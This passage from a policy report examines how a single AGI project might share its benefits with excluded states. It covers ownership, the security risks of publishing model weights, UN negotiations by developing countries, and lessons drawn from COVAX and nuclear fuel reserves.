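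Bostrom compares the fairness of open investment with that of a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96. Open investment is slightly less unequal but still very unequal, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. Charities or governments could buy shares for them.

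Those shares could be expensive. If a company with a yearly profit of $1 trillion were worth 20 times that, Ethiopia would have to pay $23 billion, about a fifth of its annual output, for the stake it would get free under Forethought's draft. India's stake would cost $200 billion. Buying before AGI arrived would be cheaper, but a poor government would be risking scarce money on one industry.

Owning shares might not bring much control either. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If one share in every hundred were a founders' share, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government could also still restrict sales abroad. A Brazilian pension fund might then earn dividends from AI that Brazilian hospitals weren't allowed to use.

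### The security case against sharing weights

If a model proves able to help someone make a biological weapon, an API supplier can block the user or change the model for everyone. But a developer that has published the weights can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). During those months, banks and power companies with access to the closed model can find and repair weaknesses before most attackers have a model as good. Publishing the newest weights immediately would remove this advantage.

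Sending weights only to trusted governments would be safer, but each copy gives thieves another target. If every holder had an independent 2 percent chance of losing its copy each year, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 17 percent with nine holders and 33 percent with twenty. Forethought proposes giving even the nine founders only encrypted parts of the weights, if technically feasible, and requiring six of them to agree before anyone could unlock the weights.

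Sharing systems could also encourage a race. A state that is far behind may see no point in competing, but a copy of the leading model might bring it close enough to try. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing profits and useful technologies could instead discourage a race, because a country would lose less if another country won.

The harm from a release depends on what attackers can already get. During the June suspension, Anthropic's tests confirmed its claim that models already on the market, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier relative of the best open-weight model, could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable. Keeping Fable from foreigners therefore did little to protect information about those vulnerabilities. This argument for openness would be weaker under a monopoly. If the ban held back other open models, publishing the project's weights would add much more to attackers'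 capabilities than publishing a company's weights does now.

### What Ethiopia and India would need

Some people think excluded states should mainly ask for material gains. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* calls for more investment in poorer countries than markets would provide, but accepts that limits on access are sometimes appropriate. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution and technology transfer with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Others think a state that receives material gains but no control remains subordinate. TRT World's *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion article about the June suspension, argues that states that claim strategic autonomy can no longer treat AI as something to buy abroad when they need it.

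Ethiopia would probably do best to put material gains first. A better malaria vaccine would help people who have never used a computer, and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body to spread access to frontier AI, but doubted how much it could do for societies that lacked the infrastructure and training to use it. Access was also expensive in early 2025, when a month of moderate API use cost about $18, or 17 percent of Ethiopia's monthly output per person, though prices were falling rapidly. Frontier weights would need expensive chips to run, and a tenth of a percent of the votes would be too few to affect decisions.

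But generous payments can make a poor state subordinate too. Tonga could hardly refuse a request from a project that paid it the equivalent of half its GDP. Ethiopia would be safer with a single payment in advance, or a permanent licence to manufacture the vaccine, than with the same value in yearly instalments that the project could stop.

India has more reason to insist on control. It would have given up frontier training and the right to buy frontier chips in return for $10 billion, which would make little difference to its economy. It has engineers who could run and adapt a model. It has also quarrelled with Washington over Russian oil, so it can expect disputes in which Washington might use India's AI supply as a bargaining tool. However, the skills its engineers would need to adapt a model to Hindi would also let them remove its safeguards, so the security objection is more serious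 for India than for Ethiopia.

A reasonable compromise would be for India to run a model one generation old in its own well-guarded data centres and use the newest one through the API. Its hospitals and tax offices could then keep working during a cutoff, and defenders elsewhere would have had months to prepare for what the older model could do. But the copy would become less useful as newer models improved. In the bargaining example, if the newest model became worth 400 and India's copy was still worth 150, India would lose 250 in a cutoff instead of 50. It would need regular replacements, and the states in good standing, with 10 percent of the shares between them, couldn't outvote a project that decided to stop sending them.

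## What developing countries have asked for in AI negotiations

No government has had to bargain with an AGI project yet, but developing countries have been negotiating over AI at the United Nations since 2024. Their statements give a fair idea of what they would want from an AGI project. The replies they have received show how much they can get while the United States and China both want their support.

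### Resolutions, a compact and a dialogue

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States and co-sponsored by more than 120 countries. Most of it concerned safe and trustworthy AI, but it also urged governments to help developing countries gain access to the technology. In July China sponsored a second resolution, on building AI capacity in poorer countries, with over 140 co-sponsors. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a fairly clear complaint about American limits on chip exports. The US co-sponsored it anyway, as China had co-sponsored the American one. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military AI.

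That September a group of UN advisers recommended a global fund for AI. Days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, without creating the fund. They instead asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. On technology transfer, the Compact used the standard UN formula, "on mutually agreed terms", which lets a company refuse to share its technology.

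In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every state. The agenda included computing skills, access to AI applications and open models, but the Dialogue could only discuss them. The United States opposed both bodies. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

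### Six demands

Most developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77, which now has 134 members and usually issues its statements jointly with China. At preparatory talks in New York in May, the Group of 77 (2026) said that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies". It asked for access to computing resources and foundational models, the large general-purpose models that others can adapt. It also criticised "measures that restrict technology flows", without mentioning the United States.

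In Geneva in July 2026, the South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries run jointly, asked governments to make technology transfer compulsory and to treat the data that AI companies train on as a "sovereign resource" (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

| Demand | What developing countries have asked for | What UN members have agreed |
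|---|---|---|
| Money | Adequate and predictable finance; for some, a global fund | To consider voluntary options |
| Compute | Equitable and affordable access | To help build capacity in high-performance computing |
| Skills and data | Training that each country directs; control over national data | To support training and discuss data |
| Technology transfer | Concessional and preferential terms; for some, compulsory transfer | Transfer on mutually agreed terms |
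| Open models | Access to foundational models; support for open source | To discuss their development |
| A seat in decisions | A strong voice in norms and standards | A forum for every state, with no power to make rules |

In another statement in May, the Group of 77 asked for "concessional and preferential terms", repeating a phrase from the UN's 2015 development goals. Governments accepted the phrase then for environmental technology, though they added "as mutually agreed". So far they haven't accepted it for AI, even with that qualification.

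Other groups of developing countries stress different goals. The African Union's 2024 strategy calls for a "development-oriented and inclusive" approach and emphasises skills, data and investment. The leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. According to Agência Brasil (2025), they wanted to balance property rights with transparency and accountability to "promote international technology transfer". They also wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. India has emphasised open technology more. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "we must democratise technology".

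### Where they disagree

The statement Uruguay delivered in Geneva for the Group of 77 didn't mention human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that Uruguay's national statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The group includes democracies and dictatorships, so it can agree on access to AI much more easily than on what governments may do with it.

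Its members also differ on data. If each country treats its data as a sovereign resource and charges for it, open models will have less training data, particularly in languages that few websites use. At a session of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the computer scientist Yann LeCun suggested that each region train a shared model on its own data and send the others only the resulting changes to the model's weights. This could produce a common model without any region handing over its data, but governments would still have to agree on who ran it.

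Speakers at the same session had different views of what is scarce. Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, said the main barrier was a lack of open models and the skills to use them, and thought countries might acquire infrastructure over time. Chenai Chair, who directs an African languages project, was more worried about documenting the continent's 2,000 or more languages. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that without useful applications nobody could run a data centre in Africa as a business. India already has many engineers and a large market, so its officials naturally worry less about both.

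Developing countries have also chosen different partners. El Salvador joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that wants stronger controls on sensitive technology, less than two weeks before it co-chaired the Geneva meeting with Estonia. It also belongs to the Group of 77, which complains about such controls.

### The fund that nobody has created

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres proposed a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion. He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent", with little computing power or expertise, to "AI developers", which train their own large models. The fund would help a group of countries rise from the bottom tier to the next over two to four years. Countries in that second tier typically have some computers in their universities and a few pilot projects. Donors, UN agencies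 and representatives of the recipients would share control, and the fund might pay out only as countries met agreed targets.

This would help, but the amount is small. If the UN divided $3 billion equally among the 92 states it classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. That would buy roughly 1,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each, with nothing left for electricity or staff. The Biden administration's cap on chip exports, which many governments considered too strict, would have let Poland or Brazil import nearly fifty times as many.

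Raising even this much through voluntary donations could be difficult. Guterres suggested that technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. At those rates, raising $3 billion would require donations on $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions. He cited as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that funds the health agency Unitaid. That charge has raised just over $2.5 billion since 2006, and it is mandatory for passengers in countries such as France.

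An African summit in April 2025 resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment in AI, mostly for itself. Guterres warned that several such pledges had no clearly identified source of funding. He also calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

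In February 2026, Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the target for the fund was $3 billion, which he called less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). When the Group of 77 (2026) spoke in Geneva in July, it asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", wording close to the Global Digital Compact's, but didn't name the fund, though the South Centre did. Later that month, Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon (UN News, *Guterres*, 2026). His term ends in December 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

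### New Delhi and Geneva

India was the first developing country to host one of the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. At least 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the previous one in Paris. India had hoped the summit would be about access, and the declaration refers to a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI. But the signatories only took note of the charter and described it as voluntary and non-binding. This made it easier for the United States to sign, but a country without compute can't use the charter to demand any.

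Private investors promised more, at least to India, the host. The Indian government counted over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. About $210 billion of this came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, mainly for data centres and energy in India. Ethiopia, with a much smaller market, could not expect similar offers.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two co-chairs wrote a summary, and participants did not negotiate a final text. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. On the divides, they called for sustained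 investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources". None of the four areas mentions a fund or technology transfer.

Developing countries did win attention. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first when the organisers consulted participants beforehand, while nearly every other group put safety first. Some experts at a Brookings meeting saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance. More than 20 countries have also nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. But the Dialogue's current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

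In Kiribati, AI monitoring of fisheries has helped recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Kanni Wignaraja, a UN official for Asia and the Pacific, called such results real wins, but "wins within a system the Pacific did not design" (Karim 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*).

### Two rival offers

China has presented itself as the sponsor of these demands. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, published an action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. A year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai. China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke there in favor of open-source AI and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept".

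Experts at the Brookings meeting thought that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity through companies that publish their model weights than through diplomacy. They described WAICO as mostly a matter of appearances, with no clear commitments and few African members. Chinese companies may not keep releasing free models, however. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, although Chinese laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing.

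The United States offers developing countries access to better models and chips, mainly through its export programme and Pax Silica. In New Delhi it also announced a technology corps within the Peace Corps, which would send American volunteers to help with AI projects abroad. It is much less willing to discuss rules, and rejects most of developing countries' demand for a say in making them. At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

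The United States and China each warn customers about the other. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesperson predicts Chinese partnerships will lead to dependency, while some African officials are making sure they can use both countries' technology. Tanzania's national fibre network came from Chinese firms and Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's technology commission, is developing a national AI model that local companies can build with either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is piloting a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

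Rivalry between suppliers helps these countries because they can turn to another supplier, so they have to concede less for access. It also discourages threats, since a supplier that cut off Tanzania would probably lose it to a rival. Large customers can ask for more. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, might use that position to demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home.

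The gains have been limited, however. Competition has brought developing countries cheap models, training and summit invitations, which both powers had their own reasons to provide, but not compulsory technology transfer or a say over frontier development, which would go against both powers' interests. The two powers can also cooperate when it suits them, and by October they had made a narrow deal on AI incidents.

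### The New International Economic Order

Developing countries made many of the same demands fifty years ago, when they had more leverage. In late 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies to countries that supported Israel, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Exporters of other raw materials hoped to do something similar. In May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a declaration on a New International Economic Order. The Group of 77 wanted better commodity prices, the right to nationalise foreign companies, lower tariffs, more aid, access to modern technology and a larger role in the IMF. The declaration called for aid "free of any political or military conditions", which in effect meant that countries could depend on aid without being subordinate to the states that gave it.

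Developing countries won some of the trade concessions they sought in the 1970s. In 1975 the European Community gave 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states duty-free access for most of their exports and set up a fund to compensate them when their earnings from certain commodities fell. In 1979 rich countries also gave their lower tariffs for developing countries a lasting legal basis.

The central proposal, a $6 billion fund to buy commodities when prices were low and sell them when prices were high, did much worse. Developing countries were asking for roughly $35 billion in today's money, more than ten times the target for the AI fund. In 1980 governments agreed to a $750 million version, which didn't come into force until 1989. By then the international tin agreement had collapsed and the coffee agreement was giving up its price controls, so the fund had little left to stabilise. Developing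 countries also wanted a binding code of conduct for technology transfer, while rich countries wanted guidelines, and those talks broke down in 1985.

The campaign faded partly because expensive oil hurt many of the Group of 77's members. They borrowed to pay for it, often from Western banks where the oil exporters had deposited their profits. American interest rates rose steeply after 1979 and commodity prices fell. In 1982, Mexico announced that it couldn't pay its debts. Governments that had demanded a new economic order now needed loans from the IMF and accepted its conditions. American policy had also hardened, and at a summit in Cancún in 1981 President Reagan insisted that bodies such as the IMF, where rich countries held most of the votes, keep their authority over these questions.

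The Group of 77 has asked for less than it did in the 1970s. It no longer threatens to nationalise anything, and it describes its financing as voluntary. This may be realistic, because no group of developing countries can do to the AI industry what the oil exporters did to Western economies in 1973. In the 1970s, developing countries' majority in the General Assembly also gave them little leverage once they needed money from the countries they had outvoted.

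### If there were only one offer

Under a single AGI project, Tanzania could still build on old American and Chinese models, but it would have to get anything better from the project. Nobody would need to offer Tanzania better terms than a rival to win its support.

The end of the Cold War gives some idea of what might follow. Both blocs had used aid to win friends. After the Soviet Union collapsed, aid from rich Western countries and Japan fell from 0.33 percent of their combined national income in 1992 to 0.22 percent in 1997. Many of these governments were also trying to reduce budget deficits, so the loss of a rival explains only part of the fall. An AGI project would have different motives too, because it would want outsiders to accept its ban on frontier training.

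Forethought's draft might therefore offer developing countries more money than they have asked for. On the earlier assumption of $1 trillion in yearly profit, it would give states in good standing a total of $100 billion a year, over thirty times the target for the UN fund. But it would deny them frontier chips and, in practice, a meaningful vote. By barring them from training models above the threshold, it would also keep them from becoming leading AI developers, the top of Guterres's ladder.

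In Geneva the Group of 77 predicted that the next divide would be less about access to technology than about "access to the capacity to shape technology". The draft would do much to close the divide in access, but it would establish the divide in capacity by treaty. A poor country might reasonably accept that exchange, since $100 billion a year could pay for many clinics and schools. It would then depend on one payer for money and one supplier for AI, and if they stopped, it could no longer turn to Beijing or Washington for a better offer.

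## COVAX and the sharing of scarce vaccines

In April 2020, eight months before anyone outside a clinical trial received a Covid vaccine, international health organisations launched COVAX to share future vaccines among all countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) led it with the children's agency UNICEF, the research funder Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half of that. The rich countries that backed it had promised to share something their own citizens urgently wanted, and states outside an AGI project might have to rely on a similar promise.

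### Who would pay, and who would be served first

In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so a government that ordered only one might have ended up without a working vaccine. COVAX planned to order many and give every participant a share of those that succeeded. Gavi compared this arrangement to an insurance policy.

Richer countries paid for their own doses, and each could order enough for 10 to 50 percent of its population. A country could pay $1.60 a dose upfront and commit to buying, or pay $3.10 upfront and keep the right to refuse particular vaccines, though Gavi expected the total cost to be the same either way. Ninety-two lower-income countries would get free doses through a donor fund, the Advance Market Commitment. Knowledge Ecology International, an American campaign group, criticised the "stark difference in treatment" between the paying countries, which COVAX's planners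 called investors, and the funded ones.

Both groups came under the same rule for dividing doses. Under WHO's *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility* (2020), countries would receive vaccines in proportion to population until each had enough for 20 percent of its people. Doses for the first 3 percent of the population would go to health and care workers. If vaccines were still scarce once countries had reached 20 percent, those most threatened by the virus would get more.

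This rule ignored doses that a country had bought elsewhere. Britain had already vaccinated most of its adults when COVAX sent it about 530,000 doses in June 2021. According to the Associated Press, that was more than twice what COVAX sent to all of Africa that month. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* reports that by December COVAX was directing its limited supply to countries with low coverage that probably had no other source.

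### Rich countries buy first

COVAX could not stop governments from buying directly from manufacturers. Britain ordered 100 million doses from AstraZeneca in May 2020, and others soon made similar deals. Critics called this vaccine nationalism, in which governments secure vaccines for their own people at the expense of others. Anthony So and Joshua Woo, in *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (2020), counted 7.48 billion doses that governments and other buyers had reserved by mid-November. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have 14 percent of the world's people. Mariângela Simão, a WHO official, said such deals would not exist in an ideal world and were in a way a danger to the plan, according to an article on the Pulitzer Center's website.

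COVAX raised its money too late to compete. Its fund for poorer countries had about $700 million in September 2020 and reached its first target of $2 billion in November. The fund eventually raised more than $12 billion, but a buyer who paid in mid-2021 was in line behind everyone who had paid in 2020.

COVAX therefore relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence for no more than $3 a dose. In February 2021 COVAX expected about 337 million doses in the first half of the year, 240 million of them from Serum. The first COVAX shipment brought 600,000 doses to Ghana on 24 February, enough for about 1 percent of Ghanaians.

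A month later, as a huge second wave of infections began in India, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports. It had already let more than 60 million doses go abroad, while the United States had exported almost none. COVAX could not make India release the doses, because its contract was with Serum. Serum resumed deliveries to COVAX only in November. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which the organisations behind COVAX commissioned, attributes the shortages before 2022 mainly to this dependence on a single source.

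| By | Planned deliveries | Actual deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | Up to 100 million | 38 million |
| End of June 2021 | About 337 million | About 90 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | Close to 1 billion |
| Closure at the end of 2023 | | Nearly 2 billion |

The March figures are from *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, and the total for the end of 2021 is from 3ie, a research organisation that worked on an earlier evaluation. Even doses that COVAX had allocated could take a long time to arrive. *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines* (Yoo, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) found that COVAX had distributed only 61 percent of its allocated doses by 23 January 2022.

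### Donated doses

To fill the gap, COVAX ordered Chinese vaccines in July 2021 and asked rich countries for their spare doses. Many donors earmarked their doses for particular countries, which undermined the rule of sharing by population. They also tended to donate only once they were sure they wouldn't need the doses, so the vaccines often arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates. UNICEF reported that in December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because the doses would soon expire. Nigeria destroyed about a million doses that it had accepted but could not use in time.

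During 2022 the shortage became a surplus. COVAX cancelled or renegotiated orders to avoid waste but kept accepting donations, probably under pressure from donors, according to RTI International. By then many countries had more vaccine than they could administer. They lacked staff and cold storage, and some people no longer wanted a vaccine that had arrived so late. A new partnership helped 34 countries where coverage was below 10 percent. Among those that COVAX also funded, the share of people with a full first course rose from 3 percent to 28 percent by May 2023.

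### Vaccination rates and deaths

| Date | High-income countries, at least one dose | Low-income countries, at least one dose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 1 in 4 people | Fewer than 1 in 500 |
| End of 2021 | About three-quarters | About 9 percent |
| End of 2023 | About 80 percent | 36 percent |

The 92 countries eligible for free doses did better as a group, with 57 percent of their people fully vaccinated by the end of 2023, according to RTI International. But this group includes India, which made nearly all its own vaccine and accounts for about two-fifths of those people.

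Several studies have estimated how many people died because vaccines were distributed unequally. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to data from 185 countries and then ran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million if they fitted the model to excess deaths, which include deaths not recorded as Covid. If every country had reached COVAX's goal of 20 percent coverage by the end of 2021, about 157,000 more people would have survived. At WHO's goal of 40 percent, the number would have been about 600,000.

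*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi and colleagues, 2023) modelled what would have happened if twenty low-income and lower-middle-income countries had vaccinated as fast as selected rich ones. In the model, this prevented between 54 and 94 percent of their Covid deaths, depending on the country. Getting only the doses they actually received, but earlier, prevented between 6 and 50 percent.

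The twenty-country study doesn't count any deaths that rich countries would have suffered by giving up those extra doses. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), by Sam Moore and colleagues, deals with this by redistributing only the vaccines that existed, and still finds about 1.3 million fewer deaths worldwide by the end of 2021. This is the most useful estimate for judging vaccine nationalism because it isolates the effect of sharing.

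### Critics and defenders

COVAX's critics argue that it left every important decision to people who had little reason to put it first. Rich governments could join, pay and still buy up the early supply. COVAX had purchase contracts but no right to a share of production while vaccines were scarce. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that members of the World Trade Organization suspend patents on Covid products so that more countries could make them. Members agreed to a narrow version for vaccines in June 2022, when there was already a surplus.

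The criticism that donors controlled COVAX is partly right. Donors' power came mainly from money and doses, which they could send late or to the countries they preferred. Recipient governments could do little about either, even though they have as many seats as donor governments on Gavi's board, which oversaw the purchasing. Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?* also describes separate councils for the paying and the funded countries, but these could only give advice.

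COVAX's defenders point out that it delivered far more, and sooner, than any earlier effort. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, WHO distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed. Drugs that transformed HIV treatment in rich countries in 1996 reached few Africans until about 2004. COVAX's first shipment left eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating, and it eventually supplied 74 percent of the doses that low-income countries received. Gavi credits it with preventing more than 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. That figure may be somewhat high, since a few of those countries would have found vaccines elsewhere, though the poorest had hardly any alternative.

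The two sides are mostly answering different questions. COVAX was much better than nothing for Ethiopia or Malawi, but it didn't change the order in which countries got vaccines. RTI International concludes that a future scheme must be able to work when rich countries get what they need through other channels.

### A share of production for WHO

Governments tried to fix some of this in the WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted on 20 May 2025. IISD reports that 124 countries had voted for it the day before, with none against and 11 abstaining. The United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving WHO, took no part.

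The main improvement is that WHO would have a claim on manufacturers' output. Under the text reproduced by The World and Japan Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with WHO and, in a pandemic emergency, aim to give it access to 20 percent of its output as it is produced. At least half of this would be donated and the rest offered at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the doses according to risk and need, and poor countries would no longer have to wait until rich ones had been supplied.

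Other articles address the problems with the donations of 2021. Governments should "endeavour" to share vaccines that have enough shelf life left, and to do so without earmarking them. But the 20 percent duty falls on companies, and nothing in the agreement would clearly have stopped India from halting vaccine exports. It says only that emergency trade measures should be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", and India could have argued that its halt met all four conditions. Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the agreement, says that, apart from the production scheme, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, including for technology transfer.

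The production scheme isn't in force either. Its details are left to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing", under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. Poor countries see the samples as something to bargain with, as Indonesia did in 2007 when it stopped sending WHO samples of bird flu because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The agreement doesn't open for signature until governments adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

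Governments missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The African countries want each country to keep control of its samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, and worries that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow the work and encourage companies to bypass the system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator called the demand for standard contracts a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed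 to. At the next round, it said that no country wanted its pandemic response to depend on charity (Cullinan, 2026).

The samples may be a weaker bargaining tool than these countries hope. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a company can often get the same virus or its sequence from another source. He suggests that governments impose the duty to share when a company asks for permission to sell its vaccine, a step it can't avoid. Pakistan replies that a company that finds a sequence elsewhere may still lack prompt and lawful access to it.

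The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the talks made substantial progress but reached no agreement, and that more rounds are planned for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target date. More than five years after India halted vaccine exports, WHO still has no general right to a share of the vaccines in the next pandemic.

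### What would be scarce with AI

A vaccine factory has to make every dose, but an AI project could copy a finished model almost for free. If copying were all that mattered, the project could supply Ethiopia on the same day as Germany without reducing Germany's supply.

However, running a model takes compute. If the project's data centres were full, a chip answering questions from Ethiopian clinics would be unavailable to a German company, and the members would have to decide whose work to delay. Even without any ill will towards Ethiopia, they might put their own users first, as governments put their own citizens first for vaccines in 2021, because those users would be their voters.

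A shortage of AI could last longer than the shortage of vaccines did. A person needs only a few doses, so within about eighteen months rich countries had more than they could use and gave some away. Demand for AI may have no such limit, since members could always run more copies for research, business or defence. Suppose the project had 10 million chips and copied the Pandemic Agreement by reserving 20 percent of them for outsiders, a more generous promise than any in Forethought's draft. The 7.4 billion people outside the draft's nine founding countries would have one chip for every 3,700 people. The founders would have one for every 95, or about forty times as many chips per person.

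An AI supplier could also refuse access on security grounds. Rich countries kept vaccines for their own use, not because they feared what a country like Malawi would do with them. Fear of misuse may be justified for a model that can find software vulnerabilities or help design a virus. But the evidence that a model was too dangerous to share might itbe secret, whereas outsiders could count vaccine doses in a warehouse. The American government gave a security reason for suspending foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the company disputed it. A country outside the project would be even less able to find out whether such a reason was genuine.

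Rich countries knew they had a selfish reason to share vaccines, because new variants could emerge wherever the virus spread, but they still supplied their own populations first. An AGI project's members would likewise want outsiders to be content enough to obey the ban on rival training, but in an emergency, such as a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, they would probably protect their own banks and hospitals first.

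The countries waiting for vaccines from India had other sellers. China exported more than a billion doses in 2021, and Russia also sold its own vaccine. Customers of a single AGI project would depend on it as COVAX depended on the Serum Institute, but they would have no other supplier of frontier AI. A promise of "access" would do little to help them in a shortage. A fixed share of the project's compute at all times would protect them better, in data centres spread over several countries so that no one government could halt the service. So would a reserve set aside in advance, as governments have done with nuclear fuel.

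## Guaranteed nuclear fuel supply

A nuclear fuel reserve is a stock of uranium for countries whose usual supplier has stopped selling to them. Governments set up the first ones around 2010, when fuel was plentiful, so they avoided the kind of scramble that COVAX faced for vaccines. The plants that make nuclear fuel can also make material for bombs, and governments hoped that countries sure of getting fuel would choose not to make their own. An AGI project would offer outsiders a similar bargain, in which they would leave the dangerous technology to others and receive its products.

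Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need low-enriched uranium (LEU) containing 3 to 5 percent, and bombs generally use about 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can produce either level, and a plant that has reached 5 percent has done about three-quarters of the work of reaching 90. RFE/RL's *Who Would Take Iran's Uranium?* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

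Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, but many governments think Article IV covers it. A country can therefore legally build an enrichment plant and later be only months from a bomb.

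Fuel guarantees are meant to persuade countries not to build enrichment plants. According to Arms Control Today (2015), about 12 proposals followed after Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for a new approach in 2003. President George W. Bush made the bluntest one in 2004. He wanted countries to renounce enrichment in exchange for fuel, and suppliers to stop selling enrichment equipment to any country without a working plant (Horner and Meier, *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA*).

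### Three reserves

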